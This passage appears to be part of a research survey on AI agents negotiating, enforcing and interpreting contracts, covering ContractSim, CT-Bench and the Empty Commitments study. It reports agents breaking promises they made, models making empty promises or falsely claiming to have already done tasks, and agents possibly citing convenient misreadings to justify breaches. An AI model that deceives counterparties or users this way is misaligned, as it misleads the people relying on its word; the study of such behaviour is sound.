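The satisfaction probability is the chance that parties who try to comply will meet the terms. It is 100% for the $14 contract with regular payments and 0% for the version that delays all payment until week 11. It does not measure whether the parties want to comply.

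A contract's value to a party is the payoff that party can expect if both sides are conditional compliers, agents that keep the contract until they see the other side breach it. For a caterer of this kind, a program chooses the most profitable ingredient order that gives at least a 95% chance of compliance. If no order reaches 95%, it chooses the one with the highest chance. A contract is mutually beneficial if neither party expects to do worse than it would with no deal. These values assume that the caterer plans its purchases well, so a less careful caterer could lose money on a mutually beneficial contract.

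Two other measures, feasibility and acceptance regret, concern the negotiation itself. A proposal is feasible if it states all the required terms, stays within the customer's budget and has totals that add up. The test checks only these conditions, so a feasible proposal can still demand more food than the caterer can make. Acceptance regret occurs when an agent passes over a feasible offer and later agrees to a contract that is worth less to it.

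### Two standards for a negotiator

Sajja and Zimmermann compare the models with two baselines. One, called Honest and Optimal, assumes that both agents disclose everything they know. One agent commits to accept any contract worth at least *η* to it. The other agent then chooses the contract that is best for itself among those that meet this demand and have a satisfaction probability of at least 95%. For the minimum order without randomness, the parties have $65 to divide, so a customer that insists on a gain of $35 leaves $30 for the caterer. Repeating the calculation with different values of *η*, and with all possible quantities and payments, gives the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient contracts.

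The frontier is an upper bound, because agents with private information have reasons not to be honest. Suppose a caterer's costs are $8 and the food is worth $21 to the customer. To get a better price, the caterer might claim that its costs are $13, and the customer that the food is worth only $12. If neither changes its claim, they will not make a deal, although any price between $8 and $21 would have benefited both.

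The Concessionary baseline keeps its information private. It is a simple program that starts with a high target for its own gain and lowers it as the deadline approaches. Its target on turn *t* is

*A*(*t*) = *m* + (*s* − *m*) × (1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*))

where *s* is the starting target, *m* is the least it would settle for, *T* is the last turn and *β* controls how quickly it gives way. Sajja and Zimmermann set *T* to 100, since each of the 50 rounds has two turns, and *β* to 5, which makes the program concede quickly at first and slowly later. If it starts with a target of $100 and would settle for nothing, its target is about $60 on turn 1, $37 on turn 10, $13 on turn 50 and zero on turn 100.

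The program accepts the other side's latest offer if it meets the current target. Otherwise, it makes 10,000 random changes to that offer and proposes a resulting offer whose estimated value is between the target and $10 above it. The estimates are crude. The customer's version assumes every promised dish will arrive. The caterer's version uses average ingredient prices, orders enough to cover its needs on average, and ignores spoilage and leftovers. It also rejects any contract it estimates it would have less than a 70% chance of affording.

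### What the models agreed to

The models were Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. Each played both roles against every model, including itself, which makes nine pairings. Every pairing negotiated three times in each of the six environments. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract.

Sajja and Zimmermann found that the contracts were fairly efficient without randomness, and that some pairings reached the Pareto frontier. Several pairings also came close to it with low randomness, but the results were much worse with high randomness. When they averaged each pairing's three contracts, only three of the nine pairings had mutually beneficial terms in the poorer high-randomness environment, and seven did in the richer one. All nine did in the other four environments.

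The small amount available to share explains part of this. With high randomness, a caterer that orders four units of an ingredient may receive two, three or four. One of each dish requires two units of each ingredient, so a caterer with an empty kitchen has to order four of each to be certain of having enough. At average prices this costs $24, but the dishes are worth only $21 to the customer. Leftovers reduce later orders, but up to two units of each ingredient can spoil between production weeks. A caterer that always orders just enough to be certain would spend about $102 on average over the five production weeks to make food worth $105 to the customer. That leaves about $3 to share, compared with $65 when nothing is random. A caterer that takes small risks, or stocks up when prices are low, could probably do somewhat better, but only a narrow range of prices would suit both sides.

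An agent can easily misjudge such a contract. If it multiplied the ingredient quantities in the recipes by their average prices, it would estimate a weekly cost of $12 and expect to profit at a price of $14. If it then ordered enough to be certain of delivering, it would lose about $32 over the whole contract.

Thin margins can only be part of the explanation. In the richer environment, the same dishes are worth $175 to the customer, so the parties have about $73 to share. Two of the nine pairings still failed to agree on terms that were better for both sides than no deal. None of the contracts had a clause about short deliveries, and Sajja and Zimmermann attribute part of the shortfall to this omission.

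Over all six environments, 84.9% of the 159 contracts were mutually beneficial, and the other 24 left at least one party worse off than no deal. The average satisfaction probability was 90%, but only 77.4% of contracts reached the 95% standard. These averages include the easy environments. If all 24 harmful contracts came from the two environments with high randomness, they would make up nearly half of the contracts there.

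### How the models compare with a simple program

The models tended to do worse than the Concessionary program even in the easy environments, and Sajja and Zimmermann report that the gap widened as randomness increased. The program still reached mutually beneficial contracts when randomness was high, so private information alone did not make such contracts impossible.

One possible reason is that the program allows for lost deliveries when it estimates costs. For the minimum order with high randomness, its rule is to buy three units of each ingredient, at an estimated average of $18 a week. That estimate is a little too low, but much better than $12. A language model can do the same calculation, but the negotiation doesn't require it to.

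The comparison favours the program because its results were selected from many runs, while each model pairing's result is the plain average of three negotiations. Sajja and Zimmermann varied the least that each side would accept, then kept only the contracts that had a satisfaction probability of at least 95% and that no other contract from these runs beat for both parties. The program's results therefore show what agents can achieve without sharing their secrets if they choose their demands well, but a single run could turn out worse.

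### Why a high agreement rate says little

In Davidson and colleagues' games, a model scored zero if it failed to reach an agreement, and no agreement could leave it worse off than that. The agreement rate was therefore a sensible measure of success, and early models' low rates pointed to a real weakness. In ContractSim, however, an agent can sign a contract that is worth less to it than walking away, and this still counts as an agreement. The 98% agreement rate includes all 24 contracts that were bad for at least one party. Enforcing those contracts would make matters worse by holding the losing party to its loss.

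Sajja and Zimmermann tested whether the models were too keen to reach a deal by adding instructions to the prompts. In one version, they told agents to accept a contract only if they expected it to increase their payoff. In another, they told them not to accept anything worse than an earlier offer. Neither instruction had a significant effect, though with so few negotiations a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The result suggests that the agents misjudged what the contracts were worth, since an agent that wrongly expects a profit will sign even when told to sign only profitable contracts.

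The figures for acceptance regret fit this explanation. Depending on the model, customers had passed over a better offer in 0% to 27.8% of negotiations, and caterers in 13.7% to 31.5%. But regret is judged in hindsight, and an agent may reasonably reject a good offer in the hope of a better one that never comes.

Caterers also made infeasible proposals more often than customers did. Between 69% and 88.7% of the caterers' proposals were feasible, compared with 96.5% to 99.3% of the customers'. Most of the infeasible proposals were over budget, and only the customer knows the budget. A caterer that asks for $220 may therefore be finding out how much the customer can spend, rather than negotiating poorly. All 159 final contracts were within budget, although four had totals that did not add up.

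The catering story probably isn't the cause of these problems. Sajja and Zimmermann rewrote the poorer high-randomness environment as a hotel that hires cleaners and as a start-up that rents computing services, changing only the names and the scale of the prices. Acceptance regret remained substantial in both versions.

### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

In ContractSim, both agents receive instructions stating that the caterer can only buy ingredients and cook, and that the customer can only pay. Agents in ordinary use often have less information about their own abilities. The model receives descriptions of its tools, but usually nobody tells it whether it will run again after it sends its reply.

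Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied what happens when such agents make promises. They call a promise "empty" if it concerns something to be done after the current reply and nothing in the agent's tools or software can do it. They distinguish three causes:

- The agent lacks the ability, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool.
- The agent will not be running at the right time, as when it promises a reminder for tomorrow but only runs when the user writes to it.
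- The promise depends on someone else, as when the agent says that a colleague will call but has no way to contact one.

An agent makes an empty promise when it promises something its tools do not allow it to do. An observer can identify an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it, by comparing the promise with the agent's tools. In a breach, the agent could have kept its promise but did not.

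Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request to be reminded about the rent. They sent these requests to four small open models, giving some agents no tools and others a scheduler, a memory or a way to open a ticket for human staff. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have already done something in another 8.7%. A scheduler lowered the failure rate to 14.8%. In some of the remaining failures, the agent said it would send a reminder and could have done so, but never called the tool to set one.

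The larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, usually explaining that it could not do what the user wanted. This figure may be unreliable because the same model also judged the replies, including its own. Human reviewers found that the judging system labelled too many of the small models' replies as failures. Even after counting every disputed case in the models' favour, Tang and colleagues put these models' failure rate at 31.5% or more. The choice of requests also affects the results, because over half were hand-written templates, which produced failures about twice as often as requests taken from real voice commands.

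When the small models had no tools, telling them when they would run and what they could not do between messages reduced their failure rate from 45.9% to 25%. This made no difference when they had a scheduler, because knowing the limits did not lead them to use it. Stricter instructions worked better but also made the models refuse reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones removed more failures with fewer needless refusals, but it could not turn a promise into a real reminder because it changed only the text.

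These were single replies to human users, so the failure rates don't carry over to contracts between agents. But an agent can still sign a contract that promises something it can't do. Suppose a caterer in ContractSim agrees to warn the customer two days before a late delivery. Both sides might value this clause, but the caterer couldn't keep the promise because it cannot send messages after signing. It couldn't keep a promise to refund the customer either, for a similar reason. If an agent could inspect the other side's tools before signing, it could catch such terms, though it would learn only whether the other side is able to perform, not whether it intends to.

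## Writing the contract in prose or in code

In ContractSim the agents wrote their contracts in prose, and in CoopEval the software stored them as data. The two tests differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show which form works better. Wyse and colleagues compared the two forms within a single game, CT-Bench.

### The game

CT-Bench is a modified version of Coloured Trails, an older research game about bargaining. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the same corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. They move one tile at a time, horizontally or vertically, and each move uses up one chip of the same colour as the tile they enter. The start and the goal are green. Of the other 14 tiles, seven are red and seven are blue. Red begins with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green, so neither can enter a tile of the other's colour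 without help.

A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't reach it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, which leaves 10 of the 16 chips and gives a score of 20 + 5 × 10 = 70, so the two players can score at most 140 together. This maximum is the same no matter whose chips are used for each move, because the players use 12 chips between them either way. Wyse and colleagues divide each pair's total by 140 to get the normalised joint reward.

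They used 80 boards of three types:

- On 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version of the game, players help each other through promises. Red might offer to pay for two of Blue's moves onto red tiles if Blue pays for two of Red's moves onto blue ones. When Blue later wants to enter a red tile, Red can refuse to pay and face no penalty.

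Suppose each player needs two chips from the other. If both keep their promises, each scores 70. If Blue pays for Red's two moves and Red then refuses to pay for Blue's, Red spends only four chips and scores 80, 10 more than if it had kept its promise, while Blue is stuck and scores nothing. The prompt described each agent as selfish, with instructions to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit.

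### Three kinds of contract

Wyse and colleagues tested play without contracts against three kinds of contract, which the agents negotiated before their first move. The first, a programmatic trading contract, works as follows:

1. The players discuss which tiles each will pay for. Red writes first, and they have up to eight turns.
2. A judge model reduces the conversation to a short list of tiles and chips, and each player answers whether it agrees to the list.
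3. The software stores the terms as JSON, a common text format for structured data.
4. When a player moves onto a listed tile, the software takes the chip from the other player without asking.

The prose trading contract covers the same kind of deal, but the conversation itself is the contract. Each time a player moves, a judge model rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that tile. If it does, the other player pays. An outside mechanism therefore enforces both trading contracts.

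The points contract is also programmatic, but it does not cover the chips. Each player agrees to give the other between 0 and 20 of its points if it reaches its own goal. This gives each player a stake in the other's success, but they still depend on promises to get across the board.

A small agreement might look like this in prose and in code. Tile (2,0) is red, tile (0,1) is blue, and Red is making the offer.

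| Contract | The agreement | What happens when Blue enters (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic trading | {"(2,0)": "Red pays", "(0,1)": "Blue pays"} | The software takes a red chip from Red |
| Prose trading | "I'll pay when you step onto (2,0) if you pay when I step onto (0,1)", followed by Blue's acceptance | The judge rereads the conversation, finds that it covers the tile, and Red pays |
| Points | "If I reach my goal, I give you 10 points. If you reach yours, you give me 10." | Red decides whether to pay |

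One of the GPT-4.1 agents proposed this 10-point split on a mutually dependent board. The split may be too small to change anyone's behaviour, even though it sounds fair. If Red still owes Blue two chips, Red gives up 10 points by sending them and gets 10 back when Blue finishes, so Red gains nothing by keeping its promise. The transfer has to be worth more than the chips the player still owes.

### What the contracts changed

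Without contracts, the agents broke 32% of their promises overall, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. The table shows each model's normalised joint reward when it played against a copy of itself, averaged over all boards.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | No contract | Points | Programmatic trading | Prose trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
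| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| All models | 32% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The programmatic trading contract raised the average from 0.77 to 0.89. Nearly all of this gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without a contract. The other three had little room to improve and scored about the same as before.

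Agents made 38% fewer promises under this contract, because the software was already paying for some of the moves, but they were no more honest about the promises they did make and still broke 29% of them. Wyse and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which players traded chips instead of promising to pay for later moves. In that version, the same contract raised the average only from 0.81 to 0.84, which suggests that much of its value in the main game came from replacing promises that an agent could break.

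The points contract barely changed the average, but it helped somewhat on boards where one player controls a bottleneck, for example because both tiles next to the goal are its colour. Such a player can take its partner's help, secure its own route and then refuse to let the partner through, like the coal mine in Hart's example. Players in this position broke 30% of their promises at the bottleneck without a contract and 21% with the points contract.

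The prose contract did worst, mainly on the mutually dependent boards. On those boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the programmatic trading contract and 46% with the prose one. On the other 60 boards, results with the prose contract were about the same as with no contract.

### Reliable and unreliable partners

In most of the experiment each model played against itself, but Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen3-30B, on the mutually dependent boards only. Adding up the two players' average scores gives these totals out of 140:

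| Red (moves first) | Blue | No contract | Points | Programmatic trading | Prose trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | 130 | 131 | 120 | 97 |
| Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 134 | 128 | 120 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-30B | 8 | 4 | 101 | 43 |
| Qwen3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 55 | 39 | 114 | 79 |

Haiku kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 kept 70% to 78% of its own. These pairs did very well without a contract, and even the programmatic trading contract lowered their total. By contrast, when Qwen3-30B moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. GPT-4.1 averaged 3 points in those games, and Qwen3-30B averaged 52. The programmatic trading contract raised GPT-4.1's average to about 49 and Qwen3-30B's to 65.

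The prose contract also helped against Qwen3-30B, though much less. So the average for prose was low because the contract did serious damage between partners that would have kept their promises, even though it gave some protection against a partner that broke them.

### Why the prose contract did worse

Wyse and colleagues argue that agents with a prose contract rely on it too heavily and stop making other deals. On the mutually dependent boards, each player needed two chips from its partner. Both kinds of trading contract supplied about 1.3 per player, so most pairs still had to arrange more trades. Pairs with the programmatic contract proposed 3.0 further exchanges of promises per game and accepted 1.4, while pairs with the prose contract proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7.

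The partner thus accepted about half of the proposals with either kind of contract, and the difference came from how often agents proposed trades. The agents' written reasoning also supports this, since those that declined to trade cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time when it was in prose and 74% of the time when it was in code. The number of proposals is stronger evidence than the stated reasons because it measures behaviour.

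Haiku's results support this explanation too. When two copies of it played on the mutually dependent boards without a contract, they averaged 70 points each, which means they got the best possible total every time. With a prose contract they averaged 39. If the contract had merely been useless, the players could have ignored it and kept exchanging promises, which Haiku nearly always keeps. They scored much lower with the contract than without it, so it must have displaced arrangements that had worked.

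This doesn't explain why an agent would overrate a prose contract more than a programmatic one. One possible reason, which has little to do with prose itself, is that each player had to work out the prose contract's terms from a conversation that might also contain mistakes and rejected offers, whereas the programmatic contract gave it a short list of tiles to approve. In one published negotiation over a programmatic contract, a GPT-4.1 agent offered a red chip for a tile that was blue. The two players then discarded another faulty list before agreeing on a third. A player with only the transcript could easily count a chip from one of the discarded lists and conclude that it had enough.

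Language models have trouble with information scattered across a conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, which also played CT-Bench, kept only 62% and 66% of their original scores. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models averaged 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop.

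Laban and colleagues found that a final message restating everything recovered part of the loss when they tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on four of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 93 with the complete instruction, 59 with the pieces spread over several turns, and 77 when a final message restated them. The models had often guessed at missing details early on and then stuck to their guesses. The tasks were things like writing code for a user, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a negotiation, but the result makes it plausible that a short final text would have helped.

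The two explanations are compatible, since an agent that misremembers the terms may stop trading because it believes the contract covers everything. To tell them apart, researchers could give players a one-paragraph prose summary to approve and keep the rest of the game the same. If the agents then traded as much as they did with the programmatic contract, the lack of a summary would explain why they had traded less before. A prose contract can be more than a transcript of the negotiation. In ContractSim, the agents wrote theirs out separately from their messages.

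Errors by the judge are another possible explanation. A check of the moves it approved found hardly any errors, but it would miss moves the judge wrongly refused to cover. Part of the gap between 46% and 61% could also be chance, since most models played each of the 20 mutually dependent boards only once per contract type.

### Who gained, and how they bargained

Agents accepted contracts 86% of the time on average. Haiku was the most reluctant, accepting 54% of the programmatic trading contracts, yet its joint reward with those contracts was among the highest. As in ContractSim, the agreement rate is a poor measure of how good the agreements are. On an independent board in particular, a player loses nothing by refusing.

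The form of the contract also influenced how the players divided the gains. In one negotiation on an asymmetric board, Blue needed one red chip. Red asked for 20 points, rejected an offer of 5 and got 18. If Red's own route takes six moves, this deal leaves Red with 83 points instead of 70 and Blue with 57 instead of none. On asymmetric boards, 39% of points contracts gave points to only one player, and for the Qwen models the figure was 74%. These contracts are lopsided, but the players' starting positions are also unequal, and Blue may still be much better off than with no deal.

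With the programmatic trading contract, 49% of the agreements on asymmetric boards had each player paying for the same number of tiles. Red gains nothing from these equal terms, because it loses 5 points for every chip it pays for Blue and saves at most 5 for every chip Blue pays for it. With this contract, Blue's average score was 68% higher than without a contract, while Red's showed no significant change.

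To gain from such a contract, Red has to find a new route through blue tiles and get Blue to give more towards it than Red gives in return. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models fail to plan the contract and the route together. On asymmetric boards without contracts, no model managed a game in which both players scored more than they could have without trading. With contracts, this happened in only 6% to 10% of games, depending on the type of contract.

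Wyse and colleagues used another model, GPT-5 mini, to label ten tactics in the negotiations. Haiku appealed to fairness in 74% of its contracts, compared with 39% for the other models. In 17.5% of their contracts, the two Llama models argued that the other player needed them more, compared with 54% for the rest. In points contracts on asymmetric boards, Red came out 7.4 points ahead on average when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Pressing the other side about a deadline gained 1.3 points on mutually dependent boards but tended to backfire on asymmetric ones. These are only correlations, and a player may make a take-it-or-leave-it offer because its position is already strong.

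Red, which always opened the negotiation, secured about 60% of the points promised in points contracts, even on boards where neither side had an advantage. When GPT-4.1 played on asymmetric boards and could see the other player's position, chips and best route, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points. When Wyse and colleagues hid this information from both sides, the gain fell to 5.1. An agent that knows how badly its partner needs help can demand more points in return, so a user whose agent is in the weaker position has a reason to keep its situation private.

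### What speaks for each form

CT-Bench covers six models, all released in 2025, and today's best models may handle a long transcript much better. Every model played against itself, apart from the pairings described above. Only GPT-4.1 played each board five times. The share of its games in which both players finished differed from the single-run result by 10 percentage points with the prose contract, 4 without a contract and about 3 or less with the programmatic contracts. The order of the contract types stayed the same.

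The game also suits code unusually well. The players can list every tile before they start, and the software tracks every chip. The game has no surprises like the lost deliveries in ContractSim or the ash in Hart's coal contract. Wyse and colleagues expect programmatic contracts to do less well in volatile environments, where nobody can foresee every outcome. CT-Bench therefore measures the disadvantages of prose in a setting where its flexibility doesn't help.

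The strongest argument for code is that a party knows in advance exactly what the software will do. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview with a researcher funded by the British research agency ARIA, Samuele Marro describes agents that negotiated agreements and then wrote them as smart contracts on a blockchain. He says this creates enforcement systems "that cannot be undermined", though the interview gives no figures. Even if he is right, the guarantee covers only the execution of the code. If the agents in CT-Bench had approved a list with the wrong tile on it, the software would still have carried out the mistake.

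Code may also need interpretation. Legal Futures' *Smart contracts* reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thinks a court should resolve a disagreement about a coded term by asking what the term would mean to a "reasonable coder". The Commission adds in Oxford Law Blogs (2021) that contracts written solely in code raise the most difficult legal questions about whether the parties have formed a contract and what it means.

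Code can also express contingency clauses, which are sometimes cited as an advantage of prose. A program can apply a clause such as "if half the order fails to arrive, deliver the rest next week" whenever the delivery is on record. Sajja and Zimmermann represent clauses of this kind as formal constraints that depend on what has happened so far. Open-ended terms, such as a duty of reasonable care, are harder to write in code.

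To benefit from prose, agents also have to use what it lets them express. In ContractSim, they added contingency clauses only when their prompts told them to. A prose contract that contains only prices, quantities and dates has the drawbacks of prose and hardly any of its benefits, so the agents might as well use a data record.

Many agreements contain both kinds of term, which is an argument for combining the forms. The Law Commission describes a hybrid contract, with some obligations in ordinary language and others in code. In 1996 the programmer Ian Grigg introduced a related idea, the Ricardian contract, which ties a legal text to machine-readable data. According to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*, two companies claim that their agents have negotiated, signed and carried out such a contract. One agent bought a logo from the other, with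 a single milestone. The agents signed a legal document electronically and linked it to a smart contract.

This is the companies' own account of one small sale, but it shows how the work might be divided. Software can hold the payment and release it when the milestone is complete. Somebody still has to decide whether the logo meets the acceptance terms, and the parties need a rule about which prevails if the text and the code conflict.

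## Reading the contract and settling what it means

Even when a contract is well drafted, someone has to decide what it requires in a particular case. Suppose a caterer's agent agrees to deliver "three pizzas a week, shortfalls to be made up" for three weeks. The caterer delivers three pizzas in the first week, one in the second and five in the third. The total is nine, as promised, but the parties can still disagree about whether the caterer kept the contract.

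| Reading of the clause | Status of 3, 1, 5 | Where this leaves the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The caterer may deliver some pizzas a week later if it catches up | Compliant | It owes $90 |
| Three pizzas are due each week, and the caterer has to deliver missing ones afterwards | Late | It owes $90, less whatever the delay cost it |
| Three pizzas are due each week, and making up a shortfall does not excuse it | In breach | It may end the contract after week two and pay $40 for four pizzas |

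The clause fits all three readings, but the purpose of the deal might help to choose between them. If the pizzas are for a weekly office lunch, five in the third week are no use to the people who went without in the second. If the customer is stocking a freezer, the delay hardly matters.

One more sentence would settle the question: "A shortfall of up to two pizzas is not a breach if the caterer delivers them the following week." Weekly deliveries of 3, 1 and 5 pizzas would then comply with the contract. The parties could instead have written that fewer than three pizzas in any week is a breach, whatever the caterer delivers later. Either sentence works, and it is easier for the agents to agree on one before they know whom it will favour.

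Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a more detailed clause of this kind for a set of ready-made contracts in ContractSim. The caterer can carry a shortfall of up to two units of a dish into the next production week. It breaches the contract if the shortfall is larger, if it falls short in two production weeks in a row, or if it falls short in the last one. The clause treats these four deliveries differently, although each adds up to nine pizzas:

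| Delivered | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 5 | Compliant | The caterer carries two pizzas forward, then delivers all five it owes |
| 3, 0, 6 | Breach | The shortfall of three is over the limit |
| 2, 3, 4 | Breach | The caterer owes four in week two, so it falls short twice in a row |
| 3, 4, 2 | Breach | The caterer falls short in the last week, and the early extra pizza does not count |

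Clear clauses can also combine in surprising ways. The same sample contract lets the customer deduct the price of missing dishes from its next payment, and makes the deduction final. If the caterer is one pizza short in week 2, the customer can take $10 off the week 3 payment, but the caterer still has to deliver the missing pizza in week 4. On a literal reading, the customer gets that pizza free. This may be a deliberate penalty for lateness, but an agent that read each clause separately could easily miss it.

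### Four readers and their mistakes

If the caterer's agent reads its contractual duties too narrowly, it breaches the contract unintentionally, and if it reads them too broadly, it buys ingredients it does not need. Sajja and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to classify the breaches that agents committed against a cooperative partner, based on the agents' actions and written reasoning. On average across the three models tested, misread terms accounted for 6.4% of the customers' classified breaches and 8.8% of the caterers'. The highest figure was 18.2%, for GPT-5.6 Sol as caterer, but that is only 8 of 44 breaches.

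Misreading therefore caused few of the breaches in these tests, but the contracts were unusually explicit, and vaguer ones might be misread more often. The classification is also uncertain, because an agent that wants to breach may write down a convenient misreading as its reason.

The counterparty reads the contract to decide whether the other side has breached it. It may keep paying for goods that never come if it overlooks a breach, or end a good contract if it wrongly sees one. In the $14 catering contract from the discussion of negotiation, each production week was worth $7 to the customer and $6 to the caterer. If the customer wrongly concludes after the second delivery that the caterer is in breach and stops paying, the remaining three deliveries never happen, and the customer loses $21 and the caterer $18.

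When a judge model makes a mistake, one party pays money it did not owe or does not get something it was due. That party may have no way to appeal.

The fourth reader is a parser, a program or model that turns the contract's prose into data for software. Its errors are harder to notice because everyone who relies on the data may assume it matches the text. If the data contains a wrong price, software that uses it to collect payments will charge that price every week until the contract ends.

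### How ContractSim turns prose into numbers

ContractSim's parser is Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is also one of the three models that negotiated the contracts. It works on a contract after the negotiation, without seeing either side's private information or what happened later:

1. It fills in a form with 24 numbers. These are the prices of three dishes, the quantity of each dish in five production weeks, and six payments.
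2. If the contract states a quantity once for the whole period, the parser copies it into every week. If a term is missing or ambiguous, it leaves the space blank instead of guessing.
3. It records four kinds of contingency clause if the text states them. These let the caterer substitute other dishes, let the customer deduct money for a shortfall, carry a shortfall into the next production week, or let a party stop performing after a breach.
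4. An ordinary program checks that the form is complete and that the totals add up. It doesn't correct the agents' arithmetic, so a contract with a wrong total keeps it.

Any other clause stays in the text but does not affect the calculations. For example, a promise to use fresh basil would not change the contract's measured value.

Sajja and colleagues checked the parser's work on all 159 final agreements by hand. Every agreement fitted the form, and the parser translated every one correctly, so the true error rate for contracts like these is probably below 2%. The parser also filled in every core term for all 1,403 proposals made during the negotiations, but some of the numbers could still be wrong.

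The result is hard to apply to other contracts because the test made parsing easy. The agents' instructions required them to state every price, quantity and payment in whole numbers, and to put the complete agreement in a separate field. Sajja and colleagues chose these rules so that vague drafting would not be the reason a contract failed. The agents also left out clauses about short deliveries, the most difficult part of the form, so the manual check of their agreements provides little evidence of how well the parser handles such clauses.

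The parser's instructions say to record a carry-over clause when the caterer must make up missed dishes later, and the pizza clause's "shortfalls to be made up" fits that description. The clause sets no limit, so the software would add its default of two units per dish, although the parties never discussed one. It would then count 3, 1, 5 as compliant and 3, 0, 6 as a breach. In ContractSim this would only affect a measurement. If the same data controlled payments, the default would settle the dispute without either party knowing there was a dispute.

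### What the check of CT-Bench's judge can show

CT-Bench's judge decided, move by move, whether a prose trading contract covered a tile. Wyse and colleagues examined 1,155 moves that the judge had approved and found three errors (0.26%). In all three, the judge had confused a tile with a nearby one. In one game, it let Blue enter tile (2,0) at Red's expense, although the contract covered only (2,1) and (2,2).

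A check of approved moves can find wrong approvals but not wrong refusals. Even if the judge had also refused 100 moves that the contracts covered, the error rate among approved moves would still be 0.26%.

Wrong refusals could also lose players many more points than wrong approvals. After a wrong approval, the paying player loses one chip, worth 5 points if that player finishes. A wrong refusal can leave the other player stuck in front of a tile it cannot pay for, and a player that never reaches the goal scores nothing instead of up to 70 points. The stuck player can still ask its partner for help, but the partner may refuse. A better test would have people judge a sample of both approved and refused moves without seeing the judge's answers.

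The judge, Qwen3-235B, was also one of the six models that played the game. Its joint reward with a prose contract was slightly higher than any other model's, but its reward with a programmatic contract was higher still, so the prose result is only weak evidence that it reads its own negotiations well. Self-play can't show whether the judge favours its own model, because both parties are the same model. To detect favouritism, researchers would need to pair Qwen3-235B with a different model and count the errors that benefited each side.

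Players could catch the judge's mistakes in a programmatic contract when they approved its list of terms, but a player learned how the judge read a prose contract only when trying to move.

### How models handle harder legal questions

In ContractSim and CT-Bench, models mostly had to find numbers or tiles in a text. Early datasets for automated contract reading involved similar tasks. CUAD (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains contracts in which legal experts marked the clauses a reviewing lawyer would look for. ContractNLI (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) tests whether a given statement follows from a contract. Neither dataset requires a model to decide a dispute over a clause with two sensible readings.

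The more recent *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) comes closer to that problem. In it, people and models had to predict a hidden clause from the rest of a contract, much as a judge has to fill a gap in an agreement. People did far better than the models on one question, perhaps because the models gave too much weight to the contract's first section, which covered product prices.

A model can also answer such questions correctly without using the contract. In one test, researchers told models that the contract was missing because of a user error and asked them to infer the answer anyway. On a preliminary set of 60 agreements, the models got 76% of the yes-or-no questions right from the description of the dispute alone, compared with 50% for guessing. *Generative Gap Filling* suggests that general expectations work well when a deal follows the norms of its industry.

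If a judge expects late deliveries to be acceptable because they usually are, it may overlook a sentence that makes punctuality essential. That would be a weakness in a judge of contracts between agents, since much of the appeal of easy negotiation is that parties can agree on unusual terms.

There is little direct evidence on whether models agree with courts about contracts. The closest research is on ordinary meaning, which is how a typical speaker would understand the words of a legal text. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) concludes that training on huge amounts of text is not enough to prepare models to judge ordinary meaning, and notes that earlier claims about their reliability rested mostly on individual examples. It also describes related work in which GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly similar answers when researchers reworded the prompt, but those answers did not correlate well with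 human judgements.

Many models are not consistent either. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested whether three models, all now old, gave the same answers when asked 500 identical legal questions again. The models were unstable on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. One of them, Gemini 1.5, was less stable on longer questions, which would be a bad sign for a judge that has to read a long negotiation. The researchers found no unsound legal analysis when they looked at how the answers varied, so a losing party might see nothing wrong with the judge's reasoning even though another run could have reached the opposite result.

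A judge's answers can also vary with the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items, pairing each item with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. It compared how often a judge gave the same answer under both wordings with how often it did so when an identical prompt was repeated. For example, if a judge gives the same answer 88% of the time across the two wordings and 95% of the time on a repeated prompt, the change of wording accounts for 7 percentage points of the disagreement.

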